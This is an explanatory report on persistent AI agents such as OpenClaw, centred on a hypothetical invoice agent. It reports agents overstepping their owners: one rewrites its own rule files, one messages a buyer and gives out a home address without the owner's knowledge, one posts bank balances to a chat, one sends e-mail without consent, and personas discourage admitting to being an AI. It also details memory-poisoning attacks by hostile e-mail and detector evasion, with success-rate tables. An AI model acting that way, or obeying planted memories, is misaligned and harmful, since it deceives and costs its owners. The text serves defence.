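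Each night at three o'clock a process that OpenClaw calls dreaming moves material from the notes into MEMORY.md. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* divides it into three phases. "Light" sorts recent notes and conversations and removes duplicates, "REM" summarises recurring themes, and "deep" decides what becomes permanent. The deep phase ranks candidates by six signals:

| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Relevance: how well the entry matched past searches | 0.30 |
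| Frequency: how many short-term signals it accumulated | 0.24 |
| Variety of the searches that found it | 0.15 |
| Recency | 0.15 |
| Recurrence over several days | 0.10 |
| Density of concept labels | 0.06 |

A candidate must also meet minimums for its score, how often the agent recalled it and how many different searches found it. The model then chooses what to add, merge and replace, and the software writes the file from the original notes. Separate checks keep out material from untrusted sources.

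The six signals don't include importance, although it made up a third of the formula in the simulation. OpenClaw rates an entry from 1 to 10 only after promoting it. Habits are therefore much more likely to be promoted than rare warnings. A note that one supplier never changes its bank details by e-mail may matter once in three years and not come up in any search before then, so it would fail the test on recall. The partner should write that note into AGENTS.md herself. Conversations started by heartbeats or timed jobs don't feed this process, so an agent that works mostly unattended learns mainly from what it writes in its daily notes.

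OpenClaw saves a copy of MEMORY.md before each rewrite and rejects any rewrite that removes more than 25% of the existing entries. The cap applies to each night separately, so in the worst case a file could keep only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of its original entries after five nights. That is unlikely, but the rule gives seeded facts no special protection, and the owner has to check the summaries to notice that one is missing.

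### Agents that edit their own instructions

OpenClaw's templates encourage the agent to rewrite its rules as well as its notes. OpenClaw's operating instructions tell the agent to update AGENTS.md when it learns a lesson. The *SOUL.md template* opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and closes by calling the file the agent's own to evolve. The template also asks the agent to tell the user about any change, but the agent can edit that request too.

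The owner can also have the agent rewrite SOUL.md. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* includes a ready-made prompt that tells the agent to delete every rule that could appear in an employee handbook. This is bad advice for the design firm, because "never pay a bill without a matching order" is such a rule. The guide does tell owners to keep operating rules in AGENTS.md, which would protect those rules if owners reliably did so. In Hermes Agent, a competing harness from Nous Research, the owner writes SOUL.md instead, according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*.

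Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) counts how often three of the lab's agents, Ash, Doug and Mira, wrote to such files over 22 days in February 2026. The introduction describes the headline figure as "707 files", but on the dashboard's counter it is labeled as file edits. The figure almost certainly refers to edits, because the dashboard has a separate counter for unique files and its full record covers every write or edit to a text file of this type.

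The agents made 707 edits in 335 sessions, which is about two per session, or eleven per agent per day. Not all of the edits were self-modification, because the total includes essays, task lists and a long analysis of a social network for agents, some of which the lab says no researcher requested. Writes to MEMORY.md are a better measure. There were 71, a tenth of the total and about one per agent per day. Three agents in one lab, with researchers deliberately testing them, can't establish a typical rate. Still, one change a day to the text that opens a private session is more than most owners would review, and the 71 exclude any edits to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md.

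Recording changes to the agent's files helps more than asking the agent to announce them. OpenClaw recommends keeping the workspace in a private Git repository, which stores every committed version of a file. The firm's partner could then compare this month's AGENTS.md with last month's in a minute, provided someone or something commits the changes regularly.

### The cost of rereading the seed

If each half-hourly heartbeat makes one model call, the harness sends the invoice agent's 6,000 tokens of seed files 48 times a day for heartbeats alone. That is 288,000 tokens a day, or 8.64 million in a 30-day month, which costs the firm about $26 at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens. Providers usually discount the opening part of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text, and OpenClaw puts its stable files near the front to get this discount. But if the provider keeps that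 text for only a few minutes, the discount will have expired by the next heartbeat.

Conversation history can use far more tokens than the seed. Zhang (2026) estimates in *Heartbeat*, a change to OpenClaw's code, that a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens when it carries the earlier conversation and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At the default interval of 30 minutes, or 48 heartbeats a day, carrying the conversation uses about 4.8 million tokens daily. OpenClaw lengthens the default interval to an hour for some kinds of Anthropic login.

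Another, riskier way to save money is OpenClaw's light context option, which leaves the workspace files out of heartbeat runs. The agent then checks the mailbox at 3 a.m. without information on the firm's payment habits or its rule on discounts. Owners are most likely to turn this option on to cut the bill for unattended runs, when nobody will notice that the rules are missing.

### How far a persona steers, and whether it drifts

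A persona file changes an agent's tone quite reliably. It is much less certain whether the file governs the agent's decisions over weeks, because most published experiments use single conversations and no files.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots a persona or rule in the system prompt, had them talk in pairs, and tested whether each still followed its own prompt. Within eight rounds, the chatbots followed their prompts significantly less. The researchers propose that this happens because the model gives less weight to the opening text as the conversation grows. They tested Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are old, and current models probably follow an instruction for longer.

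More recent evidence suggests that the subject of a conversation also affects whether a model stays in its usual assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in the internal activity of three open models that separates this character from others. Conversations about coding kept the models near the assistant end, while conversations about the model's own nature, or with an emotionally vulnerable user, moved them away from it. Further away, they were more likely to behave strangely or harmfully. This is a concern for an agent that is given a file about becoming someone and left running. Bau Lab's Doug, for example, wrote essays about AI identity. An agent that processes invoices has fewer such conversations, which is a modest reason to keep its SOUL.md plain.

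Keeping the persona in files can either correct drift or preserve it. If a persona fades during a long conversation, a new session restores it, because the harness inserts the original text again. But if the agent has written its altered habits into SOUL.md or MEMORY.md, the new session loads those instead. In an early case from the simulated town, Isabella, a café owner planning a party, kept receiving suggestions from other characters and rarely refused any. Her interests shifted until she said she loved English literature, which nobody had written into her persona. A persistent agent that deals daily with insistent clients could adopt a generous refund policy in the same way, without anyone intending harm.

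No one has yet run the test that would settle the matter for these systems, which is to give the same agent a fixed set of decisions every week for some months, once with writable persona files and once with locked ones. Meanwhile, a firm can run a small version by keeping twenty old invoices and occasionally checking whether the agent still handles them as it did at the start.

### Invented pasts

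Some owners invent a past for their agent, such as ten years in bookkeeping or a friendship with a client. The personality guide advises against making SOUL.md a life story, mainly to keep the file short and effective. A better reason is that the model can't distinguish an invented past from its true records.

Letta's instructions tell the agent to treat earlier sessions, including sessions with other companies' coding tools, as "YOUR past experience, not someone else's data". The sessions with other tools did happen, but a different product conducted them. This framing probably makes the agent more useful, since it will apply an old lesson without hesitation. It also makes it easy for the agent to write "I tested this last week" when it tested nothing. OpenClaw handles the same import more carefully, storing memories from other assistants in a separate, searchable folder labelled by source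 instead of merging them into MEMORY.md.

An invented career can also make a model less forthcoming about being an AI. In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, Diep (2025) gave 16 open models professional personas and asked where their expertise came from. When first asked, models playing a financial adviser disclosed that they were AI 31% of the time, and models playing a neurosurgeon did so less than 4% of the time. Explicit permission to disclose raised the overall rate from about a quarter to about two thirds, so the models could answer honestly but the persona discouraged it. The questions probed the models' training and experience rather than asking directly "are you an AI?", which many models answer truthfully even in character. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models forbids them to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

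A false starting memory can lead an agent to mislead people even if they never ask whether it is a person, and in business they usually don't. Suppose the firm's seed files contain the sentence "You have worked with our paper supplier since 2019." The supplier asks whether the agent remembers the credit terms they agreed that year, and the agent, consistent with its seeded past, says yes. That is false, and the supplier may rely on it. The sentence "The firm has bought from this supplier since 2019; the partner has the terms" gives the agent the same useful fact without the false memory. A line telling the agent to say that it is an AI adds perhaps fifteen tokens.

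### New models, restored snapshots and copies

The persona files make an agent seem the same even when its behaviour has changed. Based on attack tests by Niu and colleagues, a firm that swaps models may get an agent that is three times as easy to deceive but has the same name, memories and manner. Under Letta's instructions, a persona should be strong enough to survive such a swap. If it is, clients will be even less likely to notice the swap.

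The model can also change without the owner choosing to change it. If a provider has withdrawn the configured default model, OpenClaw falls back to the first other model in its settings. The agent's files can stay the same when this happens, so the owner should record the model's name and version with each payment or message and repeat any tests after a change.

Restoring an agent from a snapshot creates a different gap, because the restored memory doesn't reflect anything that happened after the snapshot. Suppose the firm takes a snapshot on Monday, the agent pays the $240 bill on Tuesday, and a fault on Wednesday forces the firm to restore Monday's files. The bill is still in the mailbox and the memory contains no payment, so the agent may well pay again. After any restore, someone should compare the agent's records with the card statement and the sent mail before the heartbeat starts again.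 The snapshot itself also has to exist. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* explains that NemoClaw copies the agent's workspace files before an upgrade and stops the upgrade if it can't make a complete copy. Destroying the sandbox deletes the files, and the owner can recover them only from a backup.

Moving an agent can leave part of it behind. An owner who copies only OpenClaw's workspace gets the persona and the notes, but not the transcripts or standing intents (instructions to act when some event occurs), which are stored in a separate database. The moved agent might remember every client but no longer warn the partner when one of them disputes a bill.

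Copying an agent is easy enough that other software offers to do it during installation. Hermes Agent's set-up wizard looks for an existing OpenClaw folder and, according to Nous Research, can import the persona and memories along with the lists of approved commands and permitted Telegram users. The new agent then has part of the old one's authority as well as its persona, and if nobody switches the original off, two agents share them.

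Now suppose both copies of the invoice agent share one mailbox and one card. Each reads the paper supplier's bill and pays it. The card issuer has two payments under the same credential, the supplier has two confirmations from the same address, and each copy's memory file correctly records one payment. If the partner asks either copy about the duplicate, that copy will find no second payment in its notes and may deny in good faith that there was one. Their memories then diverge further every day, for example when one copy learns of a discount that the other has refused.

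Both copies have the same name, so the firm can't use it to tell which one acted. It can find out only if the copies differ in some way visible from outside, so each should have its own revocable credential, and the log should record the container, the model and the version of the files behind every action. The partner, who set up both copies, is answerable for both payments whichever copy made them, but she can't stop one copy and leave the other running unless they have separate credentials.

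## How stored memory is corrupted and protected

In memory poisoning, someone gets false or hostile text into an agent's stored memory, and the text affects later sessions. A forger who tricks the invoice agent into paying one $240 bill has to trick it again to get more money. But if he gets the agent to record new payment details for the paper supplier, it may send him every later payment for paper, including payments on genuine bills.

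A hostile instruction in a conversation normally stops working when the conversation ends, because the next prompt doesn't contain it. If the instruction is saved to a memory file, it returns whenever the harness loads that file, and it looks more trustworthy than it did originally. For example, the model may first see the instruction in an e-mail from an outsider, which many models have had some training to treat with suspicion. It later sees the same instruction among the agent's own notes, often with no record of its source.

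### From a message to a wrong payment

An attacker can poison an agent's memory by sending it an e-mail with false payment details, without breaking into the system. Suppose a heartbeat starts the invoice agent at 2 a.m., and the harness adds such an e-mail to the prompt. The model generates an edit to MEMORY.md, just as it would if a client had moved office, and the harness saves the edit. The e-mail drops out of the prompt when the session ends. A week later, the partner tells the agent to pay the month's bills. The harness loads MEMORY.md into her private session, and the model generates a payment request using the false details.

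As with the forged bill, the container and the proxy allow every step. The delay also makes the fraud hard to trace, because the log shows a payment that the partner requested herself, but the cause is a week-old e-mail that she may never have opened.

A script that comes with a skill can edit the memory file without any request from the model.

### An attack that needs one e-mail

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hostile email could plant a false memory in an agent and affect its later decisions. The researchers ran real agent harnesses in isolated containers with a local mail server, and each agent fetched its mail with an ordinary mail program. Every inbox contained one hostile message among harmless ones. After the agent had dealt with the inbox, the researchers opened a new session and asked an everyday question to which the false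 memory was relevant.

An attack counted as a complete success only if the false claim entered the agent's memory, the agent's visible reply gave no sign of the attempt, and the later answer changed. Another language model judged all three conditions.

The researchers assumed an attacker who sends a single e-mail, doesn't know which model the victim uses, and gets no feedback. To write such e-mails, they trained a small language model against an imitation agent, rewarding the model when the agent's memory changed and the agent's reply revealed nothing. The reward was five times as large for a write to a file that the harness loads every time as for the same write to a note that the agent would have to search for.

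The 108 cases involve false facts and false preferences that could harm someone's health, finances, information, computer security or daily work. The researchers used 52 for training and the other 56 for the test. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for heartbeats and the second is for runs in which a user asked the agent to check the mail. The two Sonnet models ran in an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit, and the others ran in OpenClaw.

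| Model | False memory written | No sign in the reply | Complete success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96% / 95% | 100% / 82% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% / 52% | 73% / 52% | 71% / 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% / 93% | 95% / 80% | 80% / 71% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 95% / 98% | 95% / 21% | 79% / 21% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96% / 89% | 100% / 96% | 91% / 77% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96% / 96% | 88% / 52% | 75% / 43% |

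Averaged over the six models, the user saw no sign of the attack in 92% of heartbeat runs and 64% of user-started runs. Silence is normal during a heartbeat because the harness often contacts the owner only when something meets a condition she set.

Sonnet 4.6 resisted best. In each mode, it wrote the false memory as often as it gave the user no sign of the attack, which suggests that when it refused the write, it also told the user about the attempt. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote the false memory almost every time, but in user-started runs it often exposed the attack by accident because its internal reasoning leaked into long replies. A model that works quietly and answers briefly is more pleasant to use, but it also makes a memory attack harder to notice.

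The e-mails also worked on harnesses not used in training. With GPT-5.4, the rate of complete success during heartbeats was 80% on NanoClaw and 82% on Hermes Agent. When the researchers replaced the memory files with Mem0, a separate memory store that an agent searches by meaning, the rate was 86% on both OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

These results are for a specialised attack, and most fraudsters would do worse. Five kinds of hand-written attack got nothing into memory with GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, although the simplest succeeded completely in 79% of heartbeat runs with Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers also began with 200 false memories and kept the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour when inserted by hand, so the rates apply to false memories that are known to work once stored. The test starts in the inbox, so it leaves out spam filters, and it doesn't follow a false memory through weeks of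 further use.

The paper is unfinished. A sentence about its limitations ends in a placeholder, and its conclusion refers to memory filters and content tagging that don't appear in its results. The paper describes its central experiment in enough detail to take it seriously, but other groups should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact rates.

### Stored state in two broader evaluations

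Sixty of Niu and colleagues' attack tasks involve stored state. In 20 of them, the agent reads outside material containing a hidden directive and saves notes on it. The researchers then restart the gateway to clear the conversation and make a harmless request to see whether the directive still affects the agent. Another 10 tasks alter the memory file directly, and 10 change the gateway's settings. In the remaining 20, which have no attacker in the usual sense, the user asks the agent to save what it learned while fixing a problem, and the agent saves passwords along with the rest.

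| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 78% | 80% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 40% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 18% | 32% |

On OpenClaw, attacks succeeded in 6 of the 60 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 47 with GPT-5.1-Codex. Zhang's group left out Opus models, the family that did best here, because of their cost.

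SeClaw, the security-focused variant, more than halved the rate for GPT-5.4 but raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro and tripled it for Opus. The researchers attribute Gemini's increase to SeClaw's structured tool calls, because Gemini filled their required fields with real passwords that it had left out of free text. SeClaw also had an advantage unrelated to memory, because 6 of the 10 tasks on gateway settings targeted options it doesn't have.

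A success in this table doesn't always mean that the agent later did something wrong. Each task starts with a score of 1 and loses 0.4 if the planted text persists and 0.6 if it influences behaviour. With Opus on NemoClaw, 11 of the 60 tasks counted as successes and the average score was 0.93. Losing 0.4 on each of those 11 tasks would lower the average by 0.073, which matches that score, while a larger loss on any of them would not. If the researchers applied the formula throughout, the text persisted in all 11 tasks without changing the agent's behaviour. It could still influence a later session that the test didn't include.

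Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 attack cases on each of six related products. Twenty of the cases are classed as "persistence". None of these succeeded on MaxClaw, one succeeded on OpenClaw, one on ArkClaw, two on AutoClaw, four on KimiClaw and five on QClaw. The harness may matter, since OpenClaw and KimiClaw had different results with the same model, Kimi-K2.5, but with 20 cases each that difference could easily be chance.

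These figures are lower than the others because "persistence" here means a lasting foothold in the operating system, such as a changed start-up script, a scheduled job or an extra login key. Wang and colleagues also report success rates for a "state update" stage, which they associate with memory poisoning, but those rates only combine cases from four other categories. For OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini, 16 of the 18 successes at this stage were discovery tasks, such as finding files that contain passwords. The study therefore doesn't show how often these products accept false memories.

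A foothold, such as a hostile scheduled job, could write a false memory entry back after the owner had deleted it. This is harder in the invoice agent's container, because replacing the container would remove any foothold outside the persistent volume, and something would still have to run a foothold stored inside it.

### How a small risk adds up

The invoice agent receives about 60 messages a day, or 1,800 in 30 days. Suppose that one message in 1,000 causes a bad memory write, independently of all the others. This rate is an assumption chosen for the example, and no study measured it. The chance that the memory is still clean after 30 days is then

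0.999^1800 ≈ 0.165,

or about 17%. A bad entry becomes more likely than not after 693 messages, which takes less than 12 days. For a 95% chance of a clean month, the rate would have to be about one message in 35,000.

About two e-mails a month from the trained generator would be enough to reach the assumed rate, since 96% of its e-mails changed the memory in heartbeat runs with GPT-5.4. Honest mistakes also count, such as when the agent records a client's offer as an agreed price.

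The calculation's weakest assumption is that bad writes are independent. A forger who finds an e-mail that works will probably send it again, so bad writes would come in clusters. A firm's first bad entry could come on the first day or not for years, depending on whether a forger targets it.

### Detecting the attack

Three defences did poorly against the trained generator. Zhang and colleagues found that DataSentinel, a detector that inspects incoming e-mails, missed 92% of the hostile ones. When they used Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material, the false memory still got through in 49% of cases. AgentDoG, which audits the record of everything an agent did, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the Claude Code agent. Such tools may stop cruder attacks, but the partner shouldn't assume that an e-mail is safe because it passed one of them.

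Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done worked much better at exposing the attack. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the attack's complete successes fell from 42 of 56 cases to one. The false memory still entered the file in 38 cases, down from 53, so the user usually learned about it only after it was stored. Sonnet 4.5 disclosed less, giving no sign of the attack in a quarter of cases despite the request.

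The request takes one sentence, but someone has to read each report and remove the entry. The researchers tried it only in runs that a user had started. An owner could also ask for a daily report on heartbeat runs, but nobody has shown that it would work as well.

### Protecting the memory

Read-only seed files are the easiest safeguard to set up. The partner can put AGENTS.md and SOUL.md in a separate folder and mount it read-only, so neither the model nor a script in the container can change the rules. She then has to make every change to them herself, and the agent can no longer record lessons there. She shouldn't lock OpenClaw's entire workspace, because that would also block the daily notes.

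None of the three evaluations measured the effect of locking the seed files by itself. The Mem0 result suggests that locking them isn't enough, since the attack worked just as well when there were no core files to change. Locking protects a rule such as "never pay a bill without a matching order", but not the supplier's payment details if the agent keeps those in its notes.

Recording the source of each entry would help with the rest. The harness, not the model, should attach the sender, message identifier and date to anything the agent stores, because a hostile e-mail could cause the model to record a false source. This requires changes to the harness and makes every entry longer. Sources are also hard to keep when the agent merges ten notes into one sentence, because that sentence then needs all ten.

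Zhang and colleagues recommend source labels but didn't test them. They also say that the interfaces through which agents read e-mail typically return the "From" line without the technical data needed to check it, so a label might name the paper supplier when the forger wrote the message. The partner could still use that label to find and delete everything the agent had stored from the message.

Keeping owner and outsider content in separate stores gives stronger protection. The agent could keep the partner's instructions in one store and claims from clients and suppliers in another, and the harness could present those claims only as unverified statements. A supplier's e-mail could then add "the supplier says its payment details have changed", but it couldn't replace the details that the partner had entered. However, true information from outsiders would also stay unverified until someone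 moved it to the first store, so the partner would have to confirm each genuine change of address or price.

This separation is another of the untested recommendations. The nearest measurement comes from SeClaw, which keeps the contexts of different message channels apart. Niu and colleagues tested whether passwords spread between tasks or agents, and found that attacks succeeded 14 percentage points less often on SeClaw than on OpenClaw. However, these tests concern leaked secrets rather than false beliefs, and SeClaw also differs from OpenClaw in other ways.

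Regularly reviewing changes to the main memory file takes little work. Bau Lab's agents each wrote to MEMORY.md about once a day, so a weekly review would cover roughly seven changes per agent. At the assumed rate, the chance of a week without a bad write is 0.999^420, or about 66%. A false entry that the partner catches would last three or four days on average instead of indefinitely.

The person reviewing the agent's memory first has to recognise an attacker's entry, which is hard because a careful attacker's entry won't look odd. The generator in the study earned rewards for entries that matched the tone and format of genuine ones. For anything that affects money, the reviewer needs to check the fact outside the agent, for example by phoning the supplier on a number she already had. The daily notes are a bigger problem, because they are too long to read every week and the agent searches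 them too.

Version history makes it possible to undo a bad entry after someone finds it, but not to recover money the agent has already sent. Restoring the whole memory from before the attack also removes every genuine entry since then, about 20 of them if the fraud took 20 days to discover. Git can reverse a single change instead, but the partner would still have to look for later notes that repeat the false claim.

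Niu and colleagues found that SeClaw, which combines automatic memory checks with snapshots and rollback, reduced attacks on memory by only about one percentage point compared with OpenClaw. This is probably because the agent makes the bad write through its normal route, so the change looks authorised, and because a rollback does nothing until someone uses it. The partner should therefore keep a version history for repairs and rely on other measures to prevent bad writes.

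If memory writes require approval, the harness holds each proposed entry until the partner accepts it, which gives her a chance to stop text from an e-mail before it reaches the file. For MEMORY.md that might mean one decision a day, but if she also had to approve a note on each of the 60 daily messages, she would soon accept them without reading them. Entries from overnight heartbeats would wait until morning, but the delay would rarely matter because the firm pays its bills monthly.

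Zhang and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation only for sensitive writes, again without testing the idea. If the model decides which writes are sensitive, a hostile e-mail can influence the decision. The harness could instead require approval for every change to MEMORY.md in any session in which the agent has read outside material. This rule is cruder but doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and the firm could handle the approvals at about one change a day.

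### Why the agent still has to write

A ban on all memory writes would stop false entries, but it would also remove most of what makes a persistent agent useful. The invoice agent would start each session with no record that it had paid a bill on Tuesday, promised a client an answer by Friday or asked a supplier twice for a missing order number. The partner would have to supply these details herself or deal with the resulting mistakes. The ban would also leave the forger's hostile e-mail in the mailbox, where the agent could find it again in a search.

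It makes more sense to limit which decisions the agent can base on its stored notes. It can write freely about deadlines, conversations and preferences, where a false entry is usually only a nuisance. Payment details, discount limits and the list of people who may change them belong in records that only the partner can edit, and the payment tool should read them from there. The forger can still get a false sentence into the agent's notes, but that won't divert the next payment from the paper supplier.

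## Accounts, e-mail addresses and phone numbers

Suppose the design firm's partner wants the invoice agent to check her calendar before it agrees on a date with a supplier. She can give it her own password, a delegated token, or a separate account with which she shares the calendar. A delegated token is a credential that allows only stated actions and that she can revoke on its own. All three methods give the agent the same appointments, but they differ in what else it can reach and how hard it is to remove its access.

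### Password, token or separate account

| | Owner's password | Delegated token | Agent's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the service sees | The owner, perhaps on a new device | A named program acting for the owner | A separate user |
| What the agent can reach | Everything the owner can, usually including the security settings | The data and actions the token covers | Whatever people share with the account, plus anything it signs up for |
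| How the owner withdraws access | Change the password, end open sessions, check the recovery settings | Revoke the token in the account's settings | Suspend the account or stop sharing with it |

With the partner's password, the agent can open her security settings, and so can anyone who steers the agent by e-mail. A new recovery address or forwarding rule would remain after she changed her password, so she would have to check for those too.

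A token identifies the program to the service, but the people dealing with the account often can't see which program is acting. The Los Angeles Times article *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) describes how Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, it sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, all without his knowledge. The buyer presumably thought Robb had written the message.

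An account in the agent's own name would make such a mix-up less likely. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava recommends this kind of account, with permissions limited to what the agent needs. He co-founded Descope, which sells identity-security software, so he has a commercial interest in this advice, but the argument doesn't depend on his company's product. The drawbacks are mostly practical. The firm may have to pay for another user, someone has to share each calendar or folder, and some services allow accounts only for people.

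Owners can also give an agent access without realising it. *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a Meta employee whose Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she had never connected to it. Reuters tested this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. An iPhone blocked the same requests, and Apple has since restricted those tools on Macs.

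Meta replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. That may be accurate, since the users had agreed to something during set-up, but they had not understood it to cover private messages. To find out what an agent can read, an owner therefore needs to check the permissions on her phone and computer as well as the agent's list of connected apps. Login codes often arrive as notifications too, so a permission like this could expose them unless the phone hides them.

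### How a read-only calendar token works

Most large services issue delegated tokens through a standard called OAuth. For a read-only calendar, the usual steps are these:

1. The harness's developer registers the program with the calendar provider and receives an identifier for it.
2. The partner clicks "connect calendar". The harness generates a long random text v and calculates c = SHA-256(v), a fingerprint from which nobody can practically work out v. It then sends her browser to the provider's login page with the program's identifier, c and a scope, which names the permission it wants. Here the scope is reading calendars.
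3. She logs in on the provider's own page, so the harness never receives her password. The page shows which program is asking and for what, and she agrees.
4. The provider sends her browser back to the harness with a one-time code that expires within minutes.
5. The harness sends the code and v directly to the provider, which calculates SHA-256(v) and compares the result with c. A thief who intercepted only the code would fail here, because he doesn't have v.
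6. The provider returns an access token, which often lasts about an hour, and usually a refresh token, which the harness can exchange for new access tokens without asking her again.
7. The harness attaches the access token to each request. If the agent asks for Tuesday's appointments, the provider returns them. If it tries to delete one, the provider refuses.

The refusal in the last step comes from the provider's server, so unlike a rule in AGENTS.md, it holds whatever the agent has read.

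To withdraw access, the partner removes the program in her account settings. The refresh token then stops working, although some providers keep accepting an existing access token until it expires. Her password stays the same and her other programs keep running.

But scopes are often broad. Permission to read a calendar usually includes the medical appointments, and "read-only" doesn't restrict what the agent does with the information it reads. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* reports that Shane Mac, a start-up chief executive, gave an agent called Grok Bot read-only access to his bank accounts. The agent confused chat groups with similar names and posted his balances to his company's workplace chat on Slack.

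Revoking a token does not delete what the agent has already copied. *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (Constantin, 2026) describes Instinct, a personal agent with its own phone and computer. Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* reports that one user received a summary of his e-mails some hours after disconnecting Instinct from his Google account. The agent told him that it had stored the messages unencrypted so that it could search them later. The only source for that explanation is the agent itself, but the company's terms allow it to keep using indexed data after a user disconnects a service.

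SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* reports the same complaint from testers and one user's account of Instinct sending an e-mail without his consent. Someone who disconnects such an agent should therefore also ask the company to delete the data. The partner would also have to search the invoice agent's own notes, which may contain appointments from months ago.

### Where an agent gets a mailbox and a number

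An agent with its own accounts needs an address and a phone number where it can receive e-mail and texts. Several start-ups now sell the two together, and most of what follows comes from their own descriptions of their products.

Inkbox offers an agent e-mail, a phone number, iMessage and an internet address. Its launch text on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator, *Give your AI agents email, phone, iMessage and an internet address*, says the founders had been building agents that needed a confirmation e-mail or login code every time they logged in to a website. AgentPhone focuses on phone numbers and lets a developer give any agent a number for calls and texts through a single programming interface, according to Y Combinator's *Phone Numbers for AI Agents*. Services of this kind typically rent numbers from phone companies, assign one to the agent and pass each incoming message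 to the harness.

Notte (2025) goes furthest in automating accounts. Its agent fills in sign-up forms with the e-mail address and phone number of its assigned identity. It then retrieves any confirmation link from the mailbox and reads any code the website texts, and the software saves the new password for next time. None of the three vendors' launch texts gives a failure rate.

The passwords go into a credential vault, an encrypted store that releases credentials to authorised programs. A vault is much safer than a text file in the workspace because someone who copies the disk can't read the passwords. A well-designed vault can also record each use and fill in a password without showing it to the model. Like the firm's proxy, though, a vault prevents theft better than misuse. Bhargava is particularly worried about agents that take passwords from a vault and then have unrestricted use of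 the accounts.

Inkbox's vault also produces the six-digit codes that people normally get from an authenticator app. The app and the website share a secret k, and each calculates

code = the last six digits of a number derived from HMAC(k, ⌊t/30⌋),

where t is the time in seconds and HMAC is a function that mixes k with the number of the current 30-second interval. The code is meant to show that the person logging in has a second thing besides the password. If one vault holds both the password and k, anyone who can use the vault has both.

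That may be acceptable for a supplier's ordering site. If an account controls money, the partner should keep the authenticator on her own phone, even though this means the agent can't log in while she is asleep.

### Identity checks and the registered subscriber

To block automated sign-ups, many websites show puzzles that are meant to be hard for programs, and some reject internet phone numbers because fraudsters can buy them cheaply in bulk. Banks generally ask for an identity document. In the United States, phone companies expect businesses that send texts from software to register their name and purpose first.

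Notte advertises identities that "don't get blocked like disposable services do", and lists the first stages of opening financial accounts among their uses. Some customers will want the identities to test their own sign-up pages, which is unobjectionable. On other people's websites, the identities help a program get past checks that may exist to keep programs out. If a site's operator notices, it can close the account, and the customer would lose any orders and correspondence stored there.

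An agent can't be the registered subscriber of its phone number, because it can't sign a contract. The subscriber is normally the firm or the provisioning service, depending on the terms, and the firm should find out which before it uses the number for anything important. If the service is the subscriber, the firm may not be able to move the number to another provider. When the firm stops paying, the service may give the number to a new customer, who would then receive any login codes that websites still send to it.

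The agent's phone number also depends on the provider's standing with regulators. US providers must file their plans for preventing illegal calls in a public database, and FCC (2026), a July announcement from the US Federal Communications Commission, proposes stricter filing requirements. The commission has already removed some companies from the database, which cuts them off from US phone networks. If it removed the agent's provider, the firm could lose its login codes as well as its calls.

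### How far access to the mailbox spreads

A mailbox is also a set of spare keys, because many websites let anyone who can read a person's e-mail choose a new password. Bhargava puts e-mail first among the things people should hesitate to give an agent for this reason. Suppose the firm has registered these accounts:

| Account | What a password reset needs |
|---|---|
| File storage | A link sent to the agent's mailbox |
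| Paper supplier's ordering site | A link sent to the agent's mailbox |
| Phone service's control panel | A link sent to the agent's mailbox |
| Accounting software | The link and a code sent to the agent's number |
| Card issuer's website | The link and a code sent to the agent's number |
| Payroll | The partner's own mailbox and her authenticator app |

An intruder can take over any account that he can reset using what he already controls, and each new account may let him reset more. If he starts with only the mailbox, he can reset the file storage, the ordering site and the phone service's control panel. The control panel displays incoming texts, so he can then reset the accounting software and the card issuer's website. After two rounds of resets, he has gained access to five of the six accounts. On the card issuer's website, he might even be able to raise the $300 payment limit.

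The invoice agent's container doesn't prevent this. Its proxy would refuse a connection to the file storage company, but a forger can visit the company's website from his own computer, enter the agent's address and ask for a new password. The reset link arrives in the agent's mailbox. He then has to get the agent to forward it, perhaps by posing as the firm's technical support, and the forwarded message leaves through the permitted mail connection.

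A read-only token for the mailbox wouldn't help much either, because reading the link is the dangerous step. If the agent had such a token for the partner's own mailbox, the table would have to include every account she had ever registered under that address. This is a strong reason to give the agent its own mailbox, with few accounts registered under it.

The partner can reduce the spread further by registering the control panel, the accounting software and the card issuer's website under her own address. An intruder in the agent's mailbox could then reset only two accounts. She could also have the mail server send password links and login codes to her before they reach the harness. This filter will miss some messages with unusual wording, so moving the accounts to her address is safer.

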